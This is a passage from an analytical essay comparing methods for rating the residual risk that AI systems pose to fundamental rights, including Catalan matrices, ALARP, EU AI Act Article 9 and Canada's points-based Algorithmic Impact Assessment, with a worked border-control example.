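The lower probability was also a forecast, because the testing outside Europe had not yet been done. The method includes a stage for implementing and monitoring measures, but assessors can fill in the residual table before that stage begins. They can therefore credit a safeguard that has been planned but not implemented. The university team said rating the residual risk was one of the hardest parts of the exercise.

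The second case study, on a tool that ranks employees by their suitability for vacant posts, has no residual table. The company had already applied an internal development method with 144 controls from the Spanish data protection agency's audit guide. The assessors counted these controls from the start and rated the risk to every right as low. The "before" rating in this method may therefore already include safeguards, unlike a usual initial risk rating. An authority that compares its own "before" rating with another organisation's may be comparing a system without safeguards to one that has them.

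### What happens to the risk that remains

Mantelero and colleagues describe the assessment as a cycle. The organisation rates the risks, adds measures and reassesses the risks until the residual risk is acceptable, and only then puts the system on the market or into use. They do not specify what level of residual risk is acceptable, so one organisation can accept a medium result that another would reject.

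A competing interest can also make a residual risk acceptable. The assessors first rate each right separately, then apply a balancing test to decide whether another right or interest should prevail. In the university case, Mantelero and colleagues accept some impact on privacy because the platform benefits education. If a law requires a feature that affects a right, they treat the potential risk as acceptable to the extent that the system meets the legal requirements.

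Keeping the balancing test outside the grid is an improvement because the level shows how serious the effect on a right is, while the reasons for accepting that effect appear separately, where critics can dispute them. The exception for legal requirements needs care, however, because a statute that orders a border authority to store every traveller's facial image provides a legal basis, but a court could still find the storage disproportionate.

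For the cancer tool, the assessors considered the risk to the right to health in four situations, based on whether patients were in Europe and whether later check-ups for their illness could correct a mistake. The safeguards were mainly information for doctors, such as the types of error to expect. With these in place, the risk was medium for patients in Europe whose check-ups could correct a mistake and high in the other three situations. The case study ends with comments on the difficulty of the exercise and no decision about whether hospitals should use the tool in those three situations, which the cycle leaves open.

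In the newspaper Ara's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*, Meritxell Borràs, who heads the Catalan authority, says that when an assessment finds a significant risk, "a mechanism must be found to mitigate it", and that the mechanism should eliminate or minimise the risk. Sometimes no such mechanism exists. The cycle implies that the organisation should then not use the system, but the form has no box for that outcome, and a team under pressure can always write down another measure.

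DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a later Catalan form, combines the rights assessment with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. One of its opening questions, which the tables omit, is whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results. Its section on necessity and proportionality also comes long before the risk tables. These questions are the right place to start when assessing the border authority's plan to store a template of every face.

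### The same ratings with different results

A lookup table should at least give the same answer to any two teams that enter the same levels. The four case studies use the same tables but contain three pairs of contradictory results.

| Levels entered | Result in one case | Result in another |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability, very high exposure | Medium likelihood (employee tool, cancer tool) | Low likelihood (voice assistant) |
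| Medium likelihood, low severity | Low impact (university platform, employee tool) | Medium impact (cancer tool) |
| High likelihood, medium severity | Medium impact (university platform) | High impact (cancer tool) |

(These ratings come from the Croatian edition, and a translator may have introduced some of the differences.)

The last pair matters most. If the university team had read the table as the cancer team did, it would have rated the initial impact on non-discrimination as high. The three periodic checks would then have lowered the rating to medium, and the residual table would have appeared to show successful mitigation.

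Software could prevent slips of this kind by reading the table correctly every time. Rijo (2026) reported in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan authority released a program in October 2026 that takes four ratings for each right, records the measures and recalculates the residual risk. The authority warns that the results depend on the information and assessments an organisation enters. The program cannot check whether "medium" was the right level to enter.

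The teams also disagreed about whom to count. The cancer tool's assessors counted everyone in the ethnic groups concerned, so exposure was very high. The voice assistant's assessors counted all users. Only a limited number of these would have speech or language difficulties, so exposure was medium, as was the likelihood of discrimination. If they had counted only the users with such difficulties, exposure would have been very high. Combined with the high probability they had already assigned, this would have raised the likelihood by two levels, to very high.

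Mantelero and colleagues define exposure by the "identified population", meaning the people potentially exposed to the system, not the public at large. They do not settle whether a minority within that population should be assessed as a separate population. For non-discrimination it should be, because otherwise the group's small size will lower the rating.

None of this work measures how often independent assessors agree. Mantelero describes workshops with experts but gives no figures for agreement. In the Catalan trials, an organisation's own specialist made a first analysis, discussed it with an expert in the method, took it to a group from all the participating bodies and then revised it. This probably produced better assessments, but it could not show whether separate teams would have reached the same ratings, because the participants influenced one another. The note for EU-funded researchers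 warns applicants that ethics reviewers may assess very similar projects differently.

A useful test would have several teams rate the same system without conferring, then compare the four underlying ratings as well as the final levels. All four rights in the university case started with a medium impact, so two teams that wrote "medium" on every line would agree perfectly without distinguishing anything.

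The assessors' expertise is likely to matter too. Mantelero and colleagues say that lay people cannot carry out the assessment, and that people with suitable experience can finish a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. In practice, data protection officers did much of the work. The cancer team pointed out that these officers can be expected to know privacy law but not necessarily the law on other rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of models for the public sector, lists technical capacity among the obstacles and calls for a standard method.

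### The border model in the Catalan tables

Suppose the border authority uses the Catalan tables to rate wrongful inspections as a harm to private life. If officers clear 90% of wrong flags, an innocent traveller's chance of being wrongly held on each arrival falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. Both figures fit the description "unlikely or very unlikely", so the probability rating stays low. The exposure rating also stays very high, because the model still scores every arrival.

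The officers' check spares 45,000 people a year but leaves the likelihood unchanged. The authority's original grid had faults, but it did move the harm down a row.

The authority could fix this by defining the four levels of probability in numbers, as it did with its own bands, or by writing the number of people beside each rating. The method allows either. Mantelero and colleagues ask assessors to use previous cases and simulations when they estimate probability, so assessors should already have an estimate, which loses precision when someone converts it into a word.

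For non-discrimination, the likelihood rating depends on whom the authority counts. In the earlier example, members of one group made up a tenth of travellers and the model wrongly flagged them at four times the rate of everyone else. Because its own data show such a large gap, the authority should rate the probability of unequal treatment as high. If it measures exposure against all ten million arrivals, "some" of them belong to the group, so exposure and likelihood are both medium. If it measures exposure within the group, almost every member is exposed and the likelihood is very high. The second answer is better because the right belongs to the people in the group, but an authority that wanted to report a lower risk could still defend the first by citing the voice assistant example.

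### Scores that add, average or multiply

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, uses similar criteria: the scale of a harm (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects), its reversibility and its probability. The Council's committee on AI adopted the methodology in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. It prescribes no formula for combining the four criteria. This avoids calculations that the ratings can't support, but two teams could agree on all four ratings and still rank the harms differently. In the first stage, assessors also consider whether AI is an appropriate answer to the problem at all, so an assessment can end before anyone has rated a safeguard.

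The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had earlier prepared a more numerical proposal for the Council. Under this proposal, assessors score a harm's gravity and the number of people affected, add the two scores to get severity, and then add a score for likelihood. Mantelero criticises adding the scores. Addition works only if every step stands for the same multiple, and no one has shown that a step in gravity, such as from a serious violation to a critical one, equals a step in likelihood. Adding the number of people also means that a harm to a small minority scores lower than the same harm to a large group.

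FRIAct goes further and gives every right a percentage. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) combines a questionnaire with a scoring matrix and tries both on LoanLens, a credit-scoring system. MediaLaws' *Pre-Deployment Matrix* (2025) contains the worked scores, three of which follow.

| Right | Intensity | Effort of remediation | Severity | Probability | Impact score |
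|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6% |
| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Liberty and security | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4% |

The figures fit a simple calculation in which severity is the average of intensity and effort, and the impact score is severity multiplied by probability. Readers can at least see how each result arises, which they can't do with most coloured grids. The scores also show small differences that a four-level scale would probably hide.

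Averaging the scores for intensity and effort allows an easy remedy to offset an intense harm. An impact on dignity with an intensity of 10 and an effort of 2 has the same severity as one with 6 on both scales, even though people may regard the first as far worse while it lasts. Readers may also use the scores to make comparisons that the law doesn't support. In the same matrix, human dignity and the freedom to conduct a business both score 6%, which looks like a finding that the two impacts are equal.

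Multiplying by probability causes rank reversal again. Suppose both scales run from 1 to 10, as seems likely from the figures, and the border authority scores two of its harms. Returning someone to persecution gets 10 for intensity, 10 for effort and 1 for probability, for an impact score of 10%. A short, needless interview gets 2, 2 and 6, for a score of 12%. The interview ranks higher, as it did on the authority's own grid.

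The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What assessors rate | How the ratings combine | Can it end in "do not deploy"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantelero and colleagues | Probability, exposure, gravity, effort | Lookup tables give one level per right, with no total across rights | By implication, if repeated rounds never make the risk acceptable; no level forbids use |
| HUDERIA | Scale, scope, reversibility, probability | By judgement, with no set formula | Yes, the first stage asks whether AI is appropriate |
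| Turing Institute proposal | Gravity, number of people, likelihood | Adds the scores | Yes, a preliminary questionnaire treats some risk factors as prohibitive |
| Cosentini and colleagues | Intensity, effort, probability | The worked scores fit an average followed by a product, for each right | The scoring matrix has no cut-off that forbids use |

In the two methods with a clear way to stop a project, officials decide whether to stop it before they score its risks. This order is sensible because officials should find out whether a border programme has an unlawful purpose, or would send people back to a real risk of torture, before they rate its risks as "medium" or "high".

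### Guides and forms built on questions

Other bodies put more weight on the process than on the rating. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, published in December 2025 by the Danish Institute for Human Rights with ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, divides the work into five phases and addresses public authorities in particular. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi contributed extensively to its questionnaire. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, the guide aims to make the assessment part of how an organisation governs its systems rather than a formal compliance exercise.

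Written answers can preserve information that a coloured cell leaves out, such as why officials rejected a less intrusive option. Writing them can also become routine. ECNL and the Danish Institute warn against treating the assessment as a checklist, and the university team in Catalonia reached the same view, because a checklist cannot examine the different aspects of a right in detail. But a questionnaire without a common scale makes it harder to compare harms or to tell whether a second assessment found less risk than the first.

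Deployers will eventually have to use the European Commission's template. The Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026, together with a draft explanatory notice on who must carry out the assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The Commission's AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1), and the Commission plans to turn it into an online tool.

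Article 27(1) requires deployers to describe the risks of harm, but not to rate them before or after safeguards or to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The article also does not require deployers to wait for the market surveillance authority's approval after notifying it of the results. A public authority that honestly describes a system's risks could therefore comply with Article 27 even if it should not use the system.

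A written description of risk without a grid avoids range compression, rank reversal and arithmetic on ranks. Officials still have to decide which event a probability describes and whom to count as exposed, and they can hide a weak safeguard in a paragraph as easily as in a cell of a matrix. The border authority would do well to attach its estimates of how many people it wrongly holds to the description.

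Under Article 27, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, deployers may in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment or one carried out by the provider, and they must update the information when it changes. But an assessment from a small airport with short queues would be a poor substitute for one at the border authority's busiest crossing, even if both used the same model, because the officers' clearance rate and the travellers' nationalities could differ.

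The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December 2026. The trial will cover different kinds of deployers and uses if enough of them apply. The trial would be a good opportunity to have two teams in the same organisation complete the form separately and compare their answers.

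## Tests for deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable

None of these methods sets a level of remaining risk that an authority may take. With one officer's check in place, the border model has a residual rating of high, the orange band on the matrix, and many organisations would let a senior manager approve it at that level. But the authority couldn't use the rating to justify 5,000 wrongful inspections a year to a traveller who missed a flight. Officials chose the boundary between orange and red, so any justification has to come from their reasons for putting it there. An acceptability criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether to take a residual risk, should provide that justification.

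### What people accept and what an authority can justify

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable levels of risk from the risks people already tolerated. He compared voluntary activities such as skiing with involuntary exposures such as electric power, and estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities for a similar benefit.

People's behaviour, such as how often they complain, shows what they accept, which may differ from what anyone could justify to them. Travellers may not know that a model flagged them. They usually have no other way into the country, and some will fear that a complaint could count against them next time. A border authority that receives 12 complaints about 5,000 wrongful inspections has therefore learned very little about whether the inspections are acceptable. Conversely, public anger over one well-publicised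 error can end a system that treats people better than the procedure it replaced.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, because drivers endanger one another and each gains from being allowed to drive. A large total benefit isn't enough, because it gives people who get nothing in return no reason to accept the risk.

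Hansson's condition applies to the whole system of risk-taking, not to each risk alone. If it applied to each risk, one person who gains nothing could block a system that helps millions. But the broader scope makes the condition harder to apply, because someone has to decide what the system of risk-taking includes. For example, a resident who is wrongly held at the border also benefits from border security all year, while a tourist who is wrongly held may never come back.

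### Tests from engineering and law

The simplest criterion is a fixed threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal that an organisation sets at the planning stage. The border authority could set a limit of 6,000 wrongful inspections a year. Anyone can check whether the authority stayed within it, and officials can't easily change it after seeing the results. But the choice of number needs a separate justification, and an authority that expects 5,000 wrongful inspections will be tempted to choose 6,000. A threshold also gives the authority no reason to improve once it is below the limit.

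British safety law uses a more flexible test, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which divides risks into three zones. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treated an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. It treated a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an organisation may run a risk only after reducing it as far as reasonably practicable.

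A precaution can be "reasonably practicable" even if its costs exceed its benefits. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the English Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) that some practitioners also let the permitted disproportion grow with the risk, so an organisation has to spend more per unit of harm avoided when the danger is greater. ALARP is harder to apply to rights. Regulators have set the zones for deaths, but there are no agreed limits for wrongful searches, and an assessor who weighs a search against euros has to put a monetary value on privacy.

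Reduction as far as technically feasible is stricter, because it doesn't accept cost as a reason to leave a risk in place. But engineers can nearly always add another safeguard, so the test has no natural stopping point. It also doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Acceptable Misalignment* about robots that keep learning after their release, which may still behave unacceptably even with every available safeguard. They argue that the remaining risk must also be limited and justified, and that the assessment must stay open to revision.

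An assessor can instead weigh a system's benefits against its remaining risks. This differs from cost-benefit analysis of a safeguard, which compares the safeguard's price with the harm it prevents. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take an example from guidance on medical devices. Reducing the power of an electrosurgical unit until it no longer works would make it safer in one respect, but patients would be worse off overall. A system can also fail this test if, even with every safeguard in place, the remaining harm is too great for what the system achieves. The test's main weakness is that the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed.

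Comparing an AI system with the existing human procedure has the advantage of not requiring the system to be perfect. French railway engineers long used a version of this test, which required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaced. For an AI system, the comparison requires data on human errors, which many authorities have never collected. The old procedure may also have been discriminatory or unlawful, in which case a slightly better one could still be unlawful.

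Legal proportionality is the only one of these tests that could lead an authority to stop searching phones entirely instead of searching them less often, because it also covers the purpose of an interference and the alternatives to it. It is also the least predictable test, because courts apply it to the facts of each case, usually after the system has been in use for some time. None of these tests can make a breach of an absolute right acceptable.

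### The acceptability clause in Article 9(5)

The AI Act requires providers to ensure that residual risk is judged acceptable, but it doesn't specify a test. Under Article 9(5), as reproduced by the European Commission, risk management measures must be such that the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". The clause doesn't state who judges, or to whom the risk must be acceptable. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered "any" residual risk associated with each hazard. The final text covers "relevant" residual risk, but Article 9 doesn't define "relevant".

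Read literally, the Act requires a provider both to reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, under point (a), and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must make any feasible design change that would lower the risk further, even if the risk is already acceptable, and can't release a system with an unacceptable risk just because no further design change is feasible. On this reading, the Act has no equivalent of ALARP's bottom zone, where a risk is small enough to leave alone.

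Other parts of Article 9 weaken the strict feasibility standard. Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, which could allow the provider to consider cost. Article 9(5)(b) requires control measures only "where appropriate". A second human reviewer at the border is a control measure, not a design change, so the authority could argue that the strict standard doesn't apply to it.

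Read literally, Article 9(3) also excludes a severe risk that no one can reduce, so the provider wouldn't have to judge that risk acceptable. This can't be what lawmakers wanted, because such a risk may be the best reason not to release a system. A more sensible reading would still include it in the overall residual risk, which covers the system as a whole.

### The case for reasonableness

The phrase "technically feasible" replaced stricter wording in the Commission's proposal, which had required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that the earlier wording was unworkable, citing evidence from medical devices, where EU law already used it.

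In 2010 the European Commission objected to a medical device standard that had treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The standard's European version then stated that manufacturers had to reduce all risks without regard to economic considerations. An industry group for device certifiers reported that it was no longer clear "where to stop reducing risk". One trade publication suggested keeping the economic analysis in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" safeguards as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. In practice, "state of the art" seems to have meant current good practice in the industry.

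Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a rule that formally ignores cost leads companies to hide their cost calculations. They also doubted that industry practice was a good guide to acceptable risk. In January 2023, the New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take in response to competition from OpenAI. If the state of the art is whatever large companies do, a commercial decision like this could change what the law requires of everyone else.

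They preferred a standard of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. A court considers how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost and how far they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h, for example, would prevent accidents but make driving much less useful. Judges rarely weigh these factors with exact figures, and instead look for an obvious disproportion between the risk and the effort needed to reduce it.

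Fraser and Bello y Villarino call it a strong objection that reasonableness requires value judgements engineers have no authority to make. Commercial providers also have an interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that "as far as possible" requires the same judgements but conceals them. They would resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, suggest ALARP as a compromise because of its gross-disproportion rule, and want regulators and affected people to help decide what is acceptable. Their reply is convincing that a reasonableness test makes the value judgements more open. But a gross-disproportion rule protects people only if someone other than the provider can check the figures, because a provider that undervalues the harm of a wrongful search can make almost any safeguard look disproportionate.

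Lawmakers adopted only part of this. They dropped "as far as possible" and limited the duty to identify risks to known or "reasonably foreseeable" ones. They didn't adopt the European Parliament's wording for the acceptability clause, which would have required providers to ensure that risks were "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. Parliament also wanted providers to weigh safeguards against a system's benefits, but the final article doesn't mention benefits.

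Legal scholars have read the result differently. Jonas Schuett, whose analysis also began with the draft, explained what each paragraph of Article 9 does and offered working definitions of its undefined terms. He also suggested extending the duties to how a provider manages risk as an organisation. Schneeberger, Hötzendörfer and Tschohl argued in 2025 that removing "as far as possible" made cost-benefit analysis possible. Ebers, by contrast, considers that the final text generally doesn't allow providers to offset risk against a system's usefulness.

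These last two positions are compatible, because one concerns the cost of a safeguard and the other the benefit of the system. The drafting history gives some support to both. Lawmakers removed the phrase that had excluded cost in medical device law, and they left out Parliament's reference to benefits. But a test that excludes benefits altogether gives no reason to accept any risk. For example, if a border model catches no one, holding even one innocent traveller is unacceptable.

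### The draft European standard

In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC published prEN 18228, a draft standard on AI risk management, to support Article 9. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It has separate processes for setting the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.

An objective criterion can still set the wrong limit. Two assessors with the same data would agree on whether a system meets a limit of "no more than 6,000 wrongful inspections a year", but they would also agree if the limit were 60,000. The draft also defines the state of the art as what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology, which is the meaning Fraser and Bello y Villarino suspected. They feared that the law would leave questions of public policy to standards bodies, which in this case have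 left the question to each provider.

An annex on fundamental rights in the CEN-CENELEC draft may help with the choice. According to the contents list published with the draft, the annex covers who has a legal duty to respect a right, and the scope, strength and character of the right's protection. It also covers criteria for deciding whether an interference with a right is acceptable, including how to assess the extent of the interference. This is closer to how courts reason than a single severity scale is. But the annex is informative, so providers can follow the standard without following the annex.

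The draft isn't yet a usable standard. Its catalogue entry lists it as unpublished and not harmonised, with publication planned for 30 March 2027, about eight months before the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. CEN-CENELEC opened the public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 30 July as the closing date. A further enquiry in Germany, on a German and English version of the draft, ended on 11 November.

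Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission cited EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, on 14 October 2026. If the Commission cites the risk standard in its present form, one border authority could set its limit at 2,000 wrongful inspections and another at 6,000, and both could claim the presumption.

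Objections to the draft may also come too late for its first edition. To speed up its AI standards, CEN-CENELEC decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if its enquiry was positive. Comments on such a draft would wait until the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The quality management standard did go to a vote, so the risk standard may too.

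Fraser and Bello y Villarino had also complained that industry insiders dominate standards bodies and that civil society has little say. The European Trade Union Confederation did contribute to this draft (CEN-CENELEC, *European standards supporting the AI Act*). But the process is still hard for outsiders to follow, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

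### Judging residual risks together

A matrix can't combine its entries, so the overall residual risk needs a separate judgement. Under the medical device standard ISO 14971, the manufacturer considers all the residual risks together and weighs them against the benefits of the device's intended use. This relies heavily on judgement, but an authority can take some steps before making that judgement.

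Once an authority has added up harms of the same kind, it should check whether different harms fall on the same people. Suppose a border authority allows up to 6,000 wrongful inspections and 100 wrongful refusals of entry a year. It expects 5,000 wrongful inspections and, cautiously assuming that 1% of them end in a wrongful refusal, 50 refusals. Both figures are within their limits, but neither entry in the register would show whether the harms are concentrated on a few people. If the same 500 people are each wrongly inspected ten times, each has about a one in ten chance of being wrongly refused entry during the year.

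Safeguards can also work against each other. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact. For example, a detailed log of officers' decisions helps the authority find careless reviews, but it also stores more data about innocent travellers that someone could leak. The authority would need to rate the system with all its safeguards running together.

An overall criterion can then cover what the separate limits miss. The border authority might decide that no innocent traveller should go through more than two wrongful inspections a year, whatever the total across all travellers. It could also require a written explanation of why the system's benefits justify all the remaining risks together. Harms to different rights have no common unit, so the authority would have to justify them with reasons rather than by adding them up.

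### The border model under each test

The border authority has to decide whether 5,000 wrongful inspections a year are acceptable. Suppose it could add a second reviewer for every flag that the first officer upholds. This would cost €4 million a year and spare 2,500 people a wrongful inspection, or €1,600 per person. The grid doesn't help with this decision, because 5,000 and 2,500 both fall in the "likely" band, so the risk is rated high either way.

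Under a fixed limit of 6,000 wrongful inspections, the model passes without the second reviewer. Officers would need to clear at least 88% of wrong flags to stay within the limit, and the authority estimates that they clear 90%. But if that estimate came from a test on only 100 wrong flags, the true rate could be as low as 83%, which would mean more than 8,000 wrongful inspections. The criterion therefore has to specify whether the best estimate or the cautious one must meet the limit.

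The result of an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test depends on the value placed on sparing someone a wrongful inspection. The courts have never set a ratio at which a safeguard's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so in this example the authority refuses a safeguard only if it costs more than three times its benefit.

| Value of sparing one person | Cost divided by benefit | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP with a factor of three |
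|---|---|---|---|
| €400 | 4 | Don't hire | Don't hire |
| €1,000 | 1.6 | Don't hire | Hire |
| €2,000 | 0.8 | Hire | Hire |

In the €1,000 row, the reviewer costs more than the benefit is worth. The gross-disproportion rule still requires the authority to hire one, because the cost is not far enough above the benefit.

If the authority had to do everything feasible, it would have to hire the second reviewer and then keep adding more. Suppose each extra reviewer halved the remaining number of wrongful inspections at the same cost. The tenth would spare about five people a year, at a cost of more than €800,000 per person. The authority could also keep raising the model's threshold until it flagged no one, but then there would be no reason to run the model.

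The benefit-risk test gives yet another result. If officers clear none of the correct flags, the model leads to 800 correct stops and 5,000 wrongful ones. An authority that thinks stopping 800 impostors justifies 5,000 wrongful stops will find the model acceptable without a second reviewer. Others could reasonably disagree, and the result would probably change if most of the 800 were tourists with a relative's passport rather than traffickers.

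To compare the model with human officers, suppose that before it was introduced, officers picked travellers by their own judgement, wrongly held 4,000 a year and caught 300 of the 1,000 people they should have stopped. With one officer checking its results, the model fails on the number of innocent people held, because it holds more than 4,000. It passes that test only with the second reviewer. With or without the second reviewer, it passes on wrongful inspections per correct stop, which fall from 13 under the old procedure to about six. The authority has to choose the measure before it sees these figures.

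In a proportionality case, a court would ask whether a less intrusive measure would work as well. Adding a second reviewer would be such a measure, provided that the reviewer doesn't also clear many of the 800 correct flags. The authority could argue that this costs too much, but a court may not accept that saving €4 million justifies 2,500 needless searches. The court could also ask why every inspection has to include a phone search. Replacing most phone searches with short interviews would cost little, and an authority that considered only the second reviewer would miss this option.

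Whether the model meets Hansson's condition depends on who is wrongly held. Suppose, as before, that the model saves each traveller 30 seconds at the passport desk and that a wrongful inspection takes three hours. An average traveller has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly held on each arrival, so the expected loss is about five seconds. Measured in time alone, most people gain. If the model wrongly flags one group at four times the rate of everyone else, the group's members lose about 17 seconds on average and others about four. Both groups still gain time on average, but it is hard to call the system equitable.

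The 500 people held ten times a year lose 30 hours each, and no saving at the passport desk makes up for that. A second reviewer might reduce this to 15 hours, but that would still be impossible to justify to the people held. The reviewer needs the authority to delete a flag once an inspection has found nothing, so that the model stops selecting the same people.

| Test | Assumption | Are 5,000 wrongful inspections acceptable? | Second reviewer |
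|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Limit of 6,000, using the best estimate | Yes | Not needed |
| ALARP | €1,000 per person spared, factor of three | Not yet | Required |
| As far as technically feasible | Cost doesn't count | Not yet | Required, then a third |
| Benefit against risk | 800 correct stops are worth it | Yes | Not needed |
| Existing procedure | Officers alone wrongly held 4,000 | No | Required |
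| Legal proportionality | Reviewers clear few correct flags | Doubtful | Probably required, with fewer phone searches |
| Justifiable to each person | 500 people held ten times each | No | Not enough |

An authority that chose its test after seeing this table could defend either decision about the reviewer, so it should choose in advance. It can use more than one test. Proportionality and Hansson's condition work best as requirements the authority must meet before it considers cost, because they protect the individual traveller and can expose a bad design. ALARP is better suited to deciding how much more to spend once those requirements are met.

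The order in which the authority adopts measures can change the answer. Suppose it first deletes old flags and replaces most searches with short interviews, so that sparing someone an inspection is worth only €100. The second reviewer would then cost at least 16 times the benefit, and the authority could reasonably decline to hire one, even under ALARP.

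## Who scores the risk and who signs for it

Choosing a test in advance protects travellers only if someone can make the authority stick to it. Many governments therefore require a more senior signature or an outside opinion for systems rated as riskier. But this also gives project teams a reason to prefer a low rating, which brings fewer duties and an earlier start.

### Canada's points system

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system in decisions that affect people's rights or interests. They must also complete it for systems that only support an official's decision, including decisions on who may enter the country, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A Canadian version of the border model would need this assessment.

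The scoring rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how the government spends money and runs its departments.) The tool is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and each answer carries points.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
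|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The points for the risk questions add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The tool then converts the result to a percentage of 169 and uses it to assign the system to one of four levels.

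| Level | Score | Outside experts consulted | Who makes the final decision about a client | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may | Assistant deputy minister |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A human | Deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human | Treasury Board |

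A deputy head is a department's most senior civil servant, and assistant deputy ministers run its programmes. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* listed the approvers for Levels III and IV but required no approval at Levels I and II. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding the assistant deputy minister as the approver at Levels I and II. The tool's current instructions require departments to approve their assessments.

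Canada's method has an advantage over a matrix that each authority designs for itself, because every department answers the same questions, scored with the same weights, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final result.

However, adding up the points can understate a serious harm. The impact questions cover rights, health, economic interests and whether a decision can be reversed, but they account for only 52 of the 169 points. A system with the maximum score on all of them and zero on the rest would reach 31%, or 36% with the maximum for the type of decision, and both scores fall in Level II. A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly score points elsewhere. But the data questions carry more points than the impact questions, so a fairly harmless system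 that uses sensitive data could score higher than a harmful one that uses simple data.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A team that hasn't checked whether its decisions can be reversed may therefore get a lower score than one that has checked and found they can't.

### How one mitigation point can change the approver

Suppose the border model scores 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%. That puts it in Level III, where the deputy head must approve it. If the authority has 61 mitigation points, the score doesn't change. If it has 62, the tool deducts 15%, which leaves 83.3 points, or 49%, and puts the model in Level II.

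The model is the same in both cases, but the deputy head no longer has to approve it, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. Credit for safeguards has exempted the authority from having to provide one of the most important ones. Under the proposed approval rule, an assistant deputy minister would sign instead of the deputy head. The directive also makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for completing the assessment, so the same official could be responsible for the score and approve the system.

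The same thing can happen at each boundary.

| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with it | What the department avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% to about 29% | II | I | Review by an outside expert |
| 51% to about 58% | III | II | The deputy head's approval and a human final decision |
| 76% to about 88% | IV | III | The Treasury Board's approval and a second expert |

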